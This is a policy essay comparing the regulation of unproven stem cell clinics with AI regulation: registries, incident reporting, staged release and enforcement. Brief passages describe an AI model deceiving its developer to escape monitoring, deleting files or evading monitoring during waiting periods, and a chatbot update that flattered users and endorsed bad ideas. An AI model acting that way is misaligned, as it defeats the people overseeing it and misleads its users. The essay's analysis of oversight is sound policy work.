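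Outcome databases have been the most informative. HeartSheet's follow-up study was one, and it showed that doctors' impressions didn't match patients' survival. American hospitals must report the results of every blood stem cell transplant from a donor to a national database, so they can't hide poor results by leaving out the patients who died. The database publishes each hospital's one-year survival rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

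Registers of cell lines show which products share an origin. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding to embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, and its register eventually listed 78, of which only about 20 turned out to be usable. Today such records matter for safety. Kyoto University used one healthy donor's blood to prepare the stock of iPS cells it supplied for all ReHeart sheets. If someone found a dangerous mutation in that stock, they could use the records to find every product made from it.

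### Registers and incident reports for AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of most of the high-risk systems it lists to register each system's name, purpose and provider in a public database before sale. Public bodies that use such systems must register too, although entries on policing and migration are mostly secret. The database covers finished systems, so it won't show which general-purpose model a system uses unless the provider volunteers this. It will also contain little until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The European Commission must separately publish a list of the models in its systemic-risk tier.

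China's filing system is closer to premarket approval. A company must file with the cyberspace regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A company that builds an application on a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, so the system can handle many services. But the tests mainly cover what a model says, which is a poor guide to whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

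According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York has opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. These developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California has required such reports since January 2026 and allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

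Reporting incidents quickly won't help much if the definition of an incident is too narrow. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, but a regulator would want to hear about a theft before anyone is hurt. The law does include one type of warning sign, which is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

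The public has so far learned almost nothing from these laws. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the state's emergency office will publish its first anonymized summary in 2027. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer effort, has collected more than a thousand cases, mostly from news reports. It is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but its totals depend on what journalists cover.

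*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more complete register. Developers of frontier models would have to file an entry before release and review it twice a year. Each entry would include the model's size, training compute, training data, security measures, test results, functions, and a summary of how the developer monitors it in use. Related models could share an entry. Registration would not be a license, and governments would keep sensitive details confidential.

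The most promising part of the proposal is its enforcement method. The law would fine developers a percentage of turnover and require companies that use a frontier model to check that it is registered. This would give customers a reason to help the regulator, as health insurers do by refusing to pay for unlicensed drugs. A bank or hospital would probably comply, but someone using a downloaded model to commit fraud would not.

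This proposal resembles a register of establishments combined with a register of cell lines. Its entries for model families could show which products inherit a flaw, as the records of Kyoto's cell stock do for ReHeart. The proposal has no equivalent of a patient outcome database, and neither do the laws in Europe, China, New York or California. They provide for collecting descriptions of models and reports of accidents, but not for following a defined group of users to see what happens to them.

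A register of AI models should include a clear statement that being listed is not an approval. Any ban on advertising an audit as government approval should also apply to registration.

### Staged release and waiting periods

AI developers also have ways to release a product gradually. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, and looked for misuse between steps. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this was only weak reassurance because people could run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see how they used it. Developers now more often start by offering selected customers a new model that runs on the developers' servers, which lets the developers monitor its use.

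In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced several delays at the company. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a similar wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

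These measures and conditional approval address different dangers. Japan lets patients have a product early because they could die waiting, and it accepts the risk that the product doesn't work. Amodei's waiting periods hold back a product that is known to work, because it might speed up AI development so much that people can't keep up with checking the results. They are more like the 90-day period in which Japan's health ministry can examine the riskiest clinic treatments before any patient receives one.

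A waiting period is useful only if someone runs tests during it and a bad result can extend it. Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model deletes files or evades monitoring in ordinary work, but too short to discover slow effects, such as researchers gradually ceasing to check its output. Amodei's proposed legislation also includes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, and those measures would probably matter more than the length of the wait.

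Conditional approval expires at a deadline unless the evidence is good enough. In a staged release, by contrast, the developer normally decides when to move to the next stage, and the release continues if nobody looks for problems. Legislators could instead make permission for general release of the most capable models expire after, say, a year unless the developer had completed a study that the regulator approved beforehand.

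### What a follow-up study of AI would need

Such a study would need a comparison group, which is easier to create for AI than for surgery. A developer can give a new model to a random half of its users and leave the rest on the old one for a month. The control group doesn't need a sham operation, and the groups can contain millions of people.

A large study doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had compared the update with the old version on a small share of users, who seemed to like the update. Some of its expert testers had felt something was wrong, but the company trusted the numbers. HeartSheet's symptom ratings had much the same weakness, because they recorded how people felt about a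 treatment instead of what it did for them. A regulator would need to choose outcomes that a developer has no commercial reason to choose, such as how often people act on false medical advice.

Comparing users also misses harm to people who never used the model, such as fraud victims. To detect such harm, a regulator might compare regions or periods, but this evidence is weaker because regions and periods differ in many other ways.

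Rare disasters are harder still. If *n* people use a product and none of them suffers a particular harm, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result (at 95% confidence) is about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a trial with a million users, that is three in a million. If the developer then released the model to 500 million people, up to 1,500 of them could suffer the harm. The formula also assumes that the later users resemble the early ones. A staged release that starts with trusted customers does not meet that assumption, because criminals are mostly among the later users.

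The regulator would also need to know how many people use the model. PMDA knew that 49 patients had received HeartSheet, so it could calculate a death rate. New York and California require incident reports, but 20 incidents among a thousand users is a far higher rate than 20 among a hundred million. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count accounts and requests, probably more accurately than Japan's clinics count side effects. It knows less about the people who use other companies' products built on the model. The developer of an open-weight model may know only the number of downloads, and one download can serve one person or a million. The simplest improvement to the current laws would be to require developers to report usage along with incidents.

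Finally, someone has to be able to withdraw the product. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, whereas cells sewn to a patient's heart stay there after the therapy is withdrawn. But people come to depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A regulator that let a model become part of hospitals and payment systems during a trial period would find it very hard to end the trial, so it should limit the number and kind of users until the results are in. This approach does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

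## Did enforcement against unproven clinics work, and would it work on AI?

Most American clinics selling unproven stem cell injections never asked for FDA approval, so the agency had none to withdraw and had to try to stop the clinics one at a time as their number kept rising.

| Period | Clinics | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | About 570 | Clinics that advertised stem cell treatments online |
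| 2017–18 | About 715 | Mainly clinics using the patient's own cells |
| 2019 | About 1,000 | An estimate |
| March 2021 | 2,754 | Clinics of 1,480 businesses selling many kinds of supposed stem cell product |

The figures up to 2019 appear in *Unproven stem cell interventions* (Master, Matthews and Abou-el-Enein, 2021). The 2021 figure is from a study by Leigh Turner, who also worked on the earlier counts. Researchers made these counts mainly by searching the web for businesses that advertised to patients and listing their locations. This method misses clinics without a website and may include some that have closed. Part of the jump in 2021 may come from counting more kinds of product. Still, Turner found about four times as many businesses as five years earlier, and differences in method are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

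The boom was well under way before the FDA's main cases. The number of new online sellers of stem cell treatments doubled each year on average from 2009 to 2014, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Enforcement Will Foster Development of Safe, Effective Regenerative Therapies* (2019). The counts stop too early to show what the FDA's most important court victories achieved, since those came after March 2021, but they show that letters, inspections and a couple of injunctions weren't enough to stop the growth. There seems to be no comparable national count since.

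### What the clinics did to patients

In 2015 a Florida clinic took fat from the abdomens of three women with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, and injected cells from the fat into their eyes. All three lost their sight. The clinic had treated both eyes at the same visit. Eye doctors avoid doing this with experimental treatments because a mistake can leave the patient with no good eye.

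In 2018 at least 13 people in three states were hospitalized with bacterial infections after injections of a product made from umbilical cord blood. The patients had gone to different clinics, but Pew Charitable Trusts reports that the contamination came from a single manufacturer in California, where inspectors found inadequate screening of donated blood for HIV and hepatitis. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly reach people through many companies' products.

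Nobody knows the total harm, because many clinics don't report complications. Master and colleagues cite an estimate of 60,000 patients a year worldwide, along with cases of tumors, strokes, infections and death, but those cases can't be turned into a rate without reliable reporting. Patients who sued clinics also sought compensation for emotional distress and financial losses.

### The practice-of-medicine argument

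The FDA can inspect a clinic and send it a warning letter. If the clinic carries on, the usual next step is for the Department of Justice to ask a federal judge for an injunction, a court order to stop. In three such cases, the clinics made much the same argument that a doctor who treats patients with their own cells is practicing medicine, which the states regulate, and is not making a drug.

Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company, made the argument first. Its doctors took bone marrow or joint fluid from a patient, grew the stem cells, added an antibiotic and injected the mixture into the patient's injured joints. The FDA wrote to the company in 2008, sued in 2010 and won an injunction in 2012, which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld in February 2014.

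That court reasoned that the FDA was regulating the mixture, not the doctor's procedure. It added that the drug law contains specific exemptions for doctors, which Congress would not have needed if the law never applied to them. Treating every drug a doctor hands out as part of the practice of medicine would have left a very large gap in the law. The company went on to sell other cell treatments it considers exempt.

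US Stem Cell, the company behind the eye injections, used SVF, the cell mixture made from a patient's fat. It also sold SVF for Parkinson's disease, stroke and spinal cord injuries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The FDA sent it a warning letter in 2017, but the company kept treating patients. It replied that the agency had wrongly classed its procedures as drugs and, according to Science-Based Medicine, that stopping people from using their own cells could violate the Constitution.

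The FDA sued in May 2018. Judge Ursula Ungaro ruled for the agency on June 3, 2019, without a trial. She found that the surgical exception for tissue put back in the same operation "does not and cannot apply", according to RAPS (2019). She also found that the company would probably keep breaking the law if she didn't intervene, so on June 25 she barred it from making or distributing SVF until it complied. A second appeals court upheld her decision in 2021.

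This was fairly quick for a federal lawsuit, but four years had passed since the injuries. The order covered only SVF. The company first said it would stop selling the fat procedure, then clarified that it would keep offering other stem cell treatments, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why an FDA legal victory won’t stop controversial stem cell clinics*.

### Why one judge sided with the clinics

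The FDA sued the California Stem Cell Treatment Center on the same day it sued US Stem Cell. Two surgeons, Elliot Lander and Mark Berman, had founded the center in 2010. Their clinics in Beverly Hills and Rancho Mirage advertised SVF for dozens of conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, asthma, cancer and erectile dysfunction. A single treatment typically cost $8,900, and twelve cost $41,500. The surgeons also ran a network of doctors who followed their method and bought their cell-separating machine, the "Time Machine", for about $30,000. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024) gives these details.

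After a seven-day trial, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled for the clinics in August 2022. His findings (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2022) begin with a difficulty in the drug law, which defines a drug as an article intended to treat disease or to affect the body's structure or function. Surgeons also intend to do those things, yet the FDA doesn't approve operations. Bernal thought the line between drugs and surgery was especially unclear when a doctor removes cells, processes them and returns them to the same person. He concluded that the clinics were performing surgery and wrote that the cells were not goods that anyone could mass-produce or patent.

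He also accepted that the surgical exception covered SVF injected on the same day. He reasoned that the surgeons wanted the cells inside the fat, and that those cells went back into the patient. He thought comparing the injection with the fat as a whole would ignore the word "cells" in the regulation.

The evidence helped the clinics too. Bernal found that processing had not altered the cells, and he trusted the surgeons over the government's expert, who had analyzed the wrong enzyme. The clinics had tested their product and published the results, while the government had never collected a sample.

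But he ruled that the surgeons' mixture of SVF and a smallpox vaccine, which they had given to people with terminal cancer, was a drug. Most surprisingly, he concluded that cells sent to an outside laboratory, multiplied and injected weeks or even years later were not a drug. That is hard to reconcile with the Regenerative Sciences ruling, which also concerned cultured cells.

### Why the appeals court reversed him

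The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned Bernal's decision in September 2024. All three judges held that SVF was a drug on the plain wording of the statute. The word "article" in the statute means any thing, which includes the SVF the clinics injected, and the clinics' advertising showed that they intended it to treat disease.

The clinics hardly disputed that the law's wording covered them. They argued that reading it literally would have absurd results, such as requiring a surgeon to pause in the middle of a vein graft to attach a drug label. The judges replied that extreme hypotheticals were no reason to narrow the law, since the FDA could adjust its requirements to suit a product. They also relied on an earlier case in which a court had ruled that a doctor could be prosecuted under the drug law for reusing single-use needle guides in biopsies, even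 though the state regulated his profession.

The judges disagreed about how to read the surgical exception. Two decided from its context that the tissue removed and the tissue implanted must be the same, and SVF and fat are not. The third, Judge Friedland, thought the text was truly ambiguous and would have ruled for the FDA only because its reading was reasonable. Less than two years later, the judge in the Vitti Labs case gave no special weight to the FDA's reading of its own rules, so an agency that relies on this kind of deference is in a weak position.

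The appeals court probably read the statute more accurately, because the Supreme Court had already said that Congress intended a broad definition of a drug. But Bernal was right that the definition doesn't mark where surgery ends. The FDA drew that line in its own regulations, which allowed the clinics to contest it for years.

On October 14, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the clinics' case. In an interview with Paul Knoepfler for *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand*, Stanford law professor Hank Greely stressed that the refusal was not a decision on the merits. A later case could raise the same question, and the government could stop enforcing its position or change the rules.

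The case then went back to Judge Bernal, who had to accept that SVF was a drug but could still decide the remedy. In November 2026, *At last* (Foong, 2026) reported that the FDA had won a permanent injunction against the group.

| | Regenerative Sciences | US Stem Cell | California Stem Cell Treatment Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA intervenes | 2008 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Lawsuit | 2010 | May 2018 | May 2018 |
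| Appeals ruling for the FDA | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Injunction | 2012 | June 2019 | Reported November 2026 |

The California case took about eight and a half years from lawsuit to injunction. The clinics' lawyers at Jones Day put the number of patients at more than 14,000 in *California Stem Cell obtains complete defense ruling in FDA enforcement action* (2023). If each had paid for one treatment at $8,900, the total would be about $125 million. This estimate is rough, since prices may have changed and some patients bought several treatments, but it shows why a clinic might think a long lawsuit was worth paying for.

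### Three and a half years of grace

In November 2017 the FDA published guidance explaining which cell products needed approval. It also announced three years of enforcement discretion, during which it would generally not act against lower-risk products, to give their makers time to determine whether they needed approval and apply for it. It would still pursue more dangerous products, such as injections into the eye. During the pandemic, the FDA extended the period to the end of May 2021.

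There seems to be no public count of how many clinics used this time to seek approval, but indirect evidence suggests very few got it. By 2021 the number of clinics had more than tripled, yet the agency was still warning patients that it had approved no such product for arthritis or chronic pain, two of the most commonly advertised uses.

Nearly 70% of American clinics have no more than three practitioners, according to Master and colleagues. A practice of that size can't pay for a large clinical trial, and a clinic that stopped selling while it ran one would lose patients to competitors that kept selling. A clinic that ignored the deadline faced no penalty unless the FDA acted afterward, and there were so many clinics that each could expect to be left alone.

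The agency did not act on a large scale when the period of leniency ended. Knoepfler described its actions as "surprisingly little", according to MedicalBrief, and suspected it was waiting for Bernal's ruling before tackling hundreds of SVF clinics. Bernal ruled against the agency, and the appeals court did not reverse his decision until September 2024. For clinics selling SVF, the three and a half years of leniency may effectively have lasted almost seven.

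A grace period can still make sense, because it is fairer to companies that didn't know the rules and gives the regulator time to prepare. But the FDA needed to have its first cases ready on the day the period ended. Perhaps it also needed to require any company that wanted the extra time to register and show that it had begun a trial.

### Warning letters, refunds and bans

Warning letters are the FDA's easiest enforcement tool to use. The agency has sent many over products made from birth tissue, and it was still relying on them in August 2026, when it wrote to R3 Medical Companies. In a letter, the FDA lists a company's alleged violations and requests a response. The letter can also alert patients who look the company up. But it imposes no fine, and US Stem Cell showed that a determined company can carry on after receiving one.

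A consumer-protection case against a clinic doesn't depend on what counts as a drug. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, and Georgia's attorney general sued the founders of the Stem Cell Institute of America. The founders had advertised unproven treatments for conditions such as osteoarthritis and nerve damage, mainly to elderly and disabled people. The court found the advertisements false or misleading without having to decide how much processing turns fat into a drug.

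The ruling, announced in January 2025 (AABB, *Georgia Stem Cell Companies Banned From Marketing Treatments Following Misleading Ads*, 2025), required the founders to pay $5,155,146 in refunds and penalties and permanently banned them from offering stem cell therapy or other regenerative treatments. This remedy is better than the SVF injunction in that the founders can't just switch to a different kind of cell. It also returns money to patients. But a clinic can avoid this kind of case by making vaguer claims, and the FTC has few staff for the range of businesses it covers.

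States have acted occasionally. According to a 2018 report that Master and colleagues cite, 17 of 51 medical boards had investigated complaints about unproven stem cell treatments, which led to eight disciplinary actions in total. North Dakota's attorney general once made a clinic refund patients nearly $20,000 and pay a penalty. In October 2026 the state's current attorney general was warning residents about companies that promoted unfounded stem cell treatments at free dinners (Erickson 2026, *ND Attorney General warns of companies offering unfounded stem cell treatments*).

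Enforcement worked fairly well against particular companies but poorly against the industry. Knoepfler estimates that as many as 300 firms were selling fat-cell injections. He expects many of them to move to platelet injections, bone marrow, birth-tissue products or peptides, some of which the FDA regulates less clearly. Clinics can switch easily because they already have the patients, staff and needles.

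### Australia changed the rule instead

Australia had a wider gap in its law than the United States. Its medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, did not regulate treatments that doctors made from a patient's own cells, and dozens of clinics opened. In 2013 a 75-year-old woman with dementia died of blood loss after liposuction for a stem cell treatment at a Sydney clinic. The coroner criticized both the treatment and the lack of regulation.

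Australia's new rules took effect in July 2018, and existing providers had a year to comply. Treatment with a patient's own cells is now exempt from the regulator's control only if it takes place in an accredited hospital under a doctor responsible for the patient, and the cells are minimally processed and used for their normal function. Australia also banned advertising these exempt treatments to the public. Other products moved into stricter tiers, where makers must meet manufacturing standards and get approval before selling the riskiest products.

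The hospital requirement is especially useful because inspectors can quickly check whether a clinic has hospital accreditation, and no court has to decide how to classify cells taken from fat. The advertising ban also targets how clinics find patients. It may have made the results harder to measure, though, because researchers count clinics by their advertisements, and a clinic that deletes its website could still be treating people.

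The Australian approach looks better designed than the American one, but it hasn't been shown to work better, because no one seems to have published a count that used the same method before and after the change.

### The largest AI developers are easier to reach

The FDA's greatest difficulty was the number of clinics. Regulators of the most capable AI models have far fewer companies to watch. Those companies have offices, lawyers, large computing bills and reputations to protect, and most, like drug companies, also have future releases at stake.

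The European Commission, through its AI Office, has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and test the model, either itself or through outside experts it appoints. It can require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, only four months after these powers took effect, the Commission did not appear to have used them to fine any developer.

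The EU also had a grace period. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike the FDA's leniency, this delay ended on a date fixed in law, and the Commission knows who most of the important developers are. But if the Commission does nothing visible in the next year or two, developers could reasonably reach the same conclusion the clinics did.

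State penalties are much smaller. California can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalties compare as follows:

$$\text{EU: } 0.03 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$600\text{ million}$$

$$\text{California, one violation: } \frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$20\text{ billion}} = 0.005\%\text{ of revenue}$$

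The founders of the Georgia stem cell business had to pay five times California's maximum penalty for a single AI violation. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a developer may fear bad publicity more than the penalty. But a penalty as small as California's won't deter a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model early.

The FDA had to persuade a judge before it could permanently stop the clinics, so every delay helped them. The European Commission can issue a binding decision itself, and a developer that challenges it in court must normally comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend it. This shifts much of the burden of delay from the public to the developer.

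Even so, the Commission's enforcement isn't fast. It opened a case against the social network X under the EU's digital services law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. Its older competition case over Google's shopping service ran from 2010 until the final court ruling in 2024. A large AI developer could afford such a long dispute far more easily than two surgeons in California could.

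### Eight years and seven weeks

The FDA sued the California clinics in May 2018, a month before OpenAI published its first GPT model. By the time the clinics were under a permanent injunction, Google DeepMind had just released its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

The clinics sold essentially the same product throughout the lawsuit, so a ruling about SVF was still useful when it came. An order against one AI model could be pointless within a year, because the developer might already have replaced it. Regulators should therefore aim their orders at conduct, as the Georgia ban did. For instance, they could forbid a developer to release any model above a certain capability before completing particular tests, and the order would apply to the next model too.

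Regulators also need a way to act before a case is over, and Italy's data protection authority showed that this is possible with a hosted chatbot. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. Service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and control over their data and added an age check. The order produced these changes quickly, although privacy may not have been ChatGPT's most serious problem.

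The power to suspend a model could do a lot of damage if officials used it carelessly, since hospitals and businesses may depend on that model. The power would be safer if the law limited each suspension to a few weeks, required evidence of a serious risk, and let a judge review the decision within days. Officials could also block access only for new customers or disable only one dangerous function.

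A more practical lesson from the California trial is that AI regulators should test the product themselves. Bernal faulted the government for never sampling SVF. AI officials who rely on a developer's own test results, or on a few screenshots from users, could have the same trouble in court. Unlike the FDA, they may also find that the version that caused the harm is no longer available, because a developer can change a hosted model overnight. A regulator should be able to order a developer to preserve that version and its records as soon as an investigation begins.

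### What might replace the practice-of-medicine argument?

AI companies have their own grounds for claiming that a regulator is interfering with a legally protected activity. In the United States, the most likely is free speech. A developer can argue that a model's answers are speech and that a rule about what the model may produce is censorship.

Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, raised this defense when a Florida mother sued it over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case later settled without resolving the question. Other judges may well disagree with her, as Bernal disagreed with Ungaro about SVF.

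The argument that defeated the clinics might partly apply to AI. Courts accepted that the FDA could regulate the cell mixture without regulating the doctor's judgment. A legislature could likewise require a developer to secure its model's weights, test for dangerous abilities and report accidents, without dictating what opinions appear in the model's output. The argument weakens as a rule comes closer to dictating particular answers. Even rules on testing and reporting could face a challenge if they force a company to publish statements it disagrees with.

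Legislators can reduce the risk by writing the boundary into the law. The FDA had to defend a surgical exception it had written under statutes that never mentioned cell therapy. The AI Act at least names general-purpose models and gives the Commission explicit powers over them, but the dispute over when a modified model becomes a new one could easily become Europe's equivalent of the US dispute over fat-derived cells.

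### Small AI companies resemble the clinics

Companies that modify existing models or build products on them are more like the stem cell clinics. There are many of them, most are small, and a company forced to shut down one product can launch another under a new name. In some ways they are harder to police, because a clinic needs a building and a doctor who could lose their license, whereas a website's owner may be anonymous and live abroad.

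San Francisco's city attorney tried ordinary enforcement in August 2024 by suing the operators of 16 heavily used websites that turned photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. That is a decent result for a single city office, and it took less time than the FDA's California case. But it doesn't show that fewer people were making such images, because users could move to other sites or run a model on their own computers.

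Consumer-protection law also works on AI companies that make false claims. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Greely's warning about final victories applies here too, because the FTC has since changed course in some other cases. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, because the new administration considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

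Enforcement would usually be more efficient if it targeted the businesses that many small sellers depend on. In the cell industry, these include the manufacturer whose contaminated product reached several clinics and the California network that supplied other doctors with machines and instructions. For AI, they include the developers who sell access to their models, cloud companies, app stores, payment processors and the sites that host open-weight models. A developer can cut off a customer who builds a fraud service on its model, much as a manufacturer can stop supplying a clinic.

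This works much less well once people have a model's weights. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the country's app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download its model and run it. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of those models to another host.

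## What happens when states or countries offer looser rules?

Patients who can't get a cell treatment at home can look for a state or country that allows it, just as users can look for another host when a website bans an AI model. Since 2024, Utah, Florida and Wyoming have passed laws that let doctors give cell treatments the FDA has not approved. Nevada, Texas and Montana have laws that overlap with these.

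| State | What the law allows | For whom | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2009 | Any "nonembryonic cells" | Anyone | A licensed health worker gives the cells |
| Texas, 2017 | Adult stem cells already in a clinical trial | People with a listed terminal or severe chronic illness | Oversight by an ethics board, yearly public reports |
| Utah, 2024 | Placental cells and other human tissue products | Anyone | Written notice and signed consent |
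| Florida, 2025 | Much the same products as Utah | Patients needing orthopedic treatment, wound care or pain relief | Notice, consent, accredited supplier, test for live cells |
| Montana, 2025 | Any experimental treatment that has passed the first phase of trials | Anyone | Licensed center, consent |
| Wyoming, 2026 | The patient's own mesenchymal stem cells | Anyone | Ethics board approval or a product already in trials, registered doctor, consent |

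Nevada's legislators acknowledged the limits of their power in a clause stating that the permission indicates nothing about federal law (Nevada Legislature, 2026). A second Nevada law, *Senate Bill No. 283* (Nevada Legislature, 2023), covers experimental treatments in general. It opened them to people with severely debilitating diseases as well as the dying, and it requires makers to run a hotline for side effects and file quarterly reports. Most of the law expires in July 2027.

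Texas has the strictest of the six laws. Under the Texas Legislature's *Adult Stem Cells*, a patient qualifies only if approved treatments are unavailable or unlikely to help. The ethics board must record how the treatment affects every patient and publish its findings each year, which none of the three newer stem cell laws require. But a board needs only federal registration to qualify, so a clinic could still look for a lenient one.

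Utah's legislators presented their law as a consumer protection measure. *Utah attempts to legalize placenta cell therapy* (Verter, 2024) pointed out that the law's official summary mentioned only disclosures to patients, while its text also allowed health workers to use unapproved products. Clinics must display a notice in type of at least 40 points. Since May 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Placental Tissue Amendments* (2026) have allowed suppliers to provide cells only to health workers who have promised in writing to give patients that notice.

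The Wyoming Legislature's *Stem Cell Freedom Act* (2026) covers mesenchymal stem cells, usually obtained from bone marrow or fat, and expressly includes cells that have been multiplied in a laboratory. In 2012, a federal court stopped Regenerative Sciences from selling a treatment made with such cells in neighboring Colorado. Wyoming's act passed unanimously and took effect on July 1, according to K2 Radio.

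Montana's looser rules cover experimental treatments in general, not only stem cells. In 2023 the state dropped its requirement that patients have a particular kind of illness, and in May 2025 it created licenses for clinics that specialize in experimental treatments, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Officials were still working out the details a year later, with the state health department proposing 25 rules for these clinics in April 2026 (Norton and Chan, 2026, *Montana’s Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535*).

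### What Florida requires

Florida matters most because it is large and has many older residents. Its House of Representatives passed the law 112 to 0, according to *Stem Cell Therapy* (2025), an analysis by the chamber's staff.

The Florida Senate's *Stem cell therapy* (2025) requires the cells to come from a facility registered with the FDA and accredited by one of four named bodies, such as the American Association of Tissue Banks. The facility must thaw a sample from each lot, check that it contains live cells and send the doctor a report. Every advertisement must disclose that the FDA has not yet approved the therapy, in type as large as the largest in the advertisement.

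Before treatment, the patient signs a form that describes the therapy, its expected results, its serious risks and the alternatives, including no treatment. The form must also state that the FDA has not yet approved the therapy and encourage the patient to consult their usual doctor.

These conditions are stricter than Utah's, but they mostly concern how a facility handles cells, and none requires evidence that the treatment works. FDA registration adds little because it isn't an approval.

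The test for live cells is also weak, because the cells don't have to be stem cells. *Florida's New Stem Cell Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Fuerst Ittleman David & Joseph, makes this point and cites three studies of products sold in the United States. The studies covered seven products made from amniotic fluid, nine from amniotic membrane and five from umbilical cords, and none contained live stem cells. A patient in Florida could therefore lawfully receive a "stem cell therapy" that contains no live stem cells.

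### Why federal law still applies

A state can choose not to punish a sale, but it can't make a federal offense legal. Under the FDA's rules, a product made from a stranger's tissue needs approval if its main function depends on living cells. Florida requires the product to contain living cells, so if those cells repair a knee as sellers claim, the product needs FDA approval. If the cells do nothing, the seller may have a better argument that the product doesn't need approval, but patients have little reason to buy it.

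Florida's health department warned legislators that the FDA could act against doctors and suppliers who used the new law. The law firm Fuerst Ittleman David & Joseph adds that another Florida statute treats breaches of federal drug law as breaches of state law, so a doctor might violate that statute by doing what the new law permits.

The firm also objects to the consent form. Its phrase "not yet approved" suggests that someone has applied for approval, but Florida doesn't require a maker to apply. The form also doesn't have to warn patients that selling the product may be illegal. A more honest notice would state the product's federal status and whether anyone is running a trial.

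All of this may matter little to a clinic that federal inspectors never visit. The FDA took more than eight years to get an injunction against one group in California. State medical boards can act against doctors more easily because they control medical licenses, but Wyoming's board can no longer punish a registered doctor solely for giving this therapy, as long as the doctor meets medical standards of care. Wyoming also bars its officials from trying to block patients' access. The state has therefore increased the need for federal enforcement without making it easier.

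Cannabis offers a precedent. California allowed its medical use in 1996, and many other states followed. In 2005 the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could still ban it, even when people grew it at home for their own use. The federal government kept the ban but tolerated most of the state-licensed trade, which became a large industry. Stem cell clinics could grow in the same way, although some of them claim that a single treatment will rebuild a joint, and cannabis shops don't usually make claims that strong.

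### The arguments for and against

Supporters of looser rules say that federal approval takes too long. Senator Eric Barlow, who sponsored Wyoming's bill, said federal officials are "not approving things fast enough" (Sonntag, 2026, *Wyoming Lawmakers Move To Bypass FDA On Stem Cell Treatments*). He argues in a campaign statement that the state shouldn't stand in the way of patients and doctors who act responsibly (Barlow for Wyo, *Barlow Introduces Stem Cell Freedom Act as FDA Delays Persist*). Without looser rules, some patients would go abroad, where American officials have no control over the treatment.

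A stronger version of this argument applies to treatments that use a patient's own cells. A company can patent a drug and recover the cost of its trials, but it may struggle to do that with a simple procedure that any clinic can copy. If nobody will ever pay for the trial, telling patients to wait for the results amounts to a permanent ban. The argument is much weaker for umbilical cord products, which a company can mass-produce and sell under a brand name.

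The freedom to take a risk is also most valuable to people who have little time left. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 covers only patients with life-threatening illnesses who have exhausted approved treatments, and only products that have passed the first phase of trials. Someone in Florida with a sore knee doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. They can sign a form listing the "anticipated results", but without a controlled trial the doctor doesn't know what results to expect.

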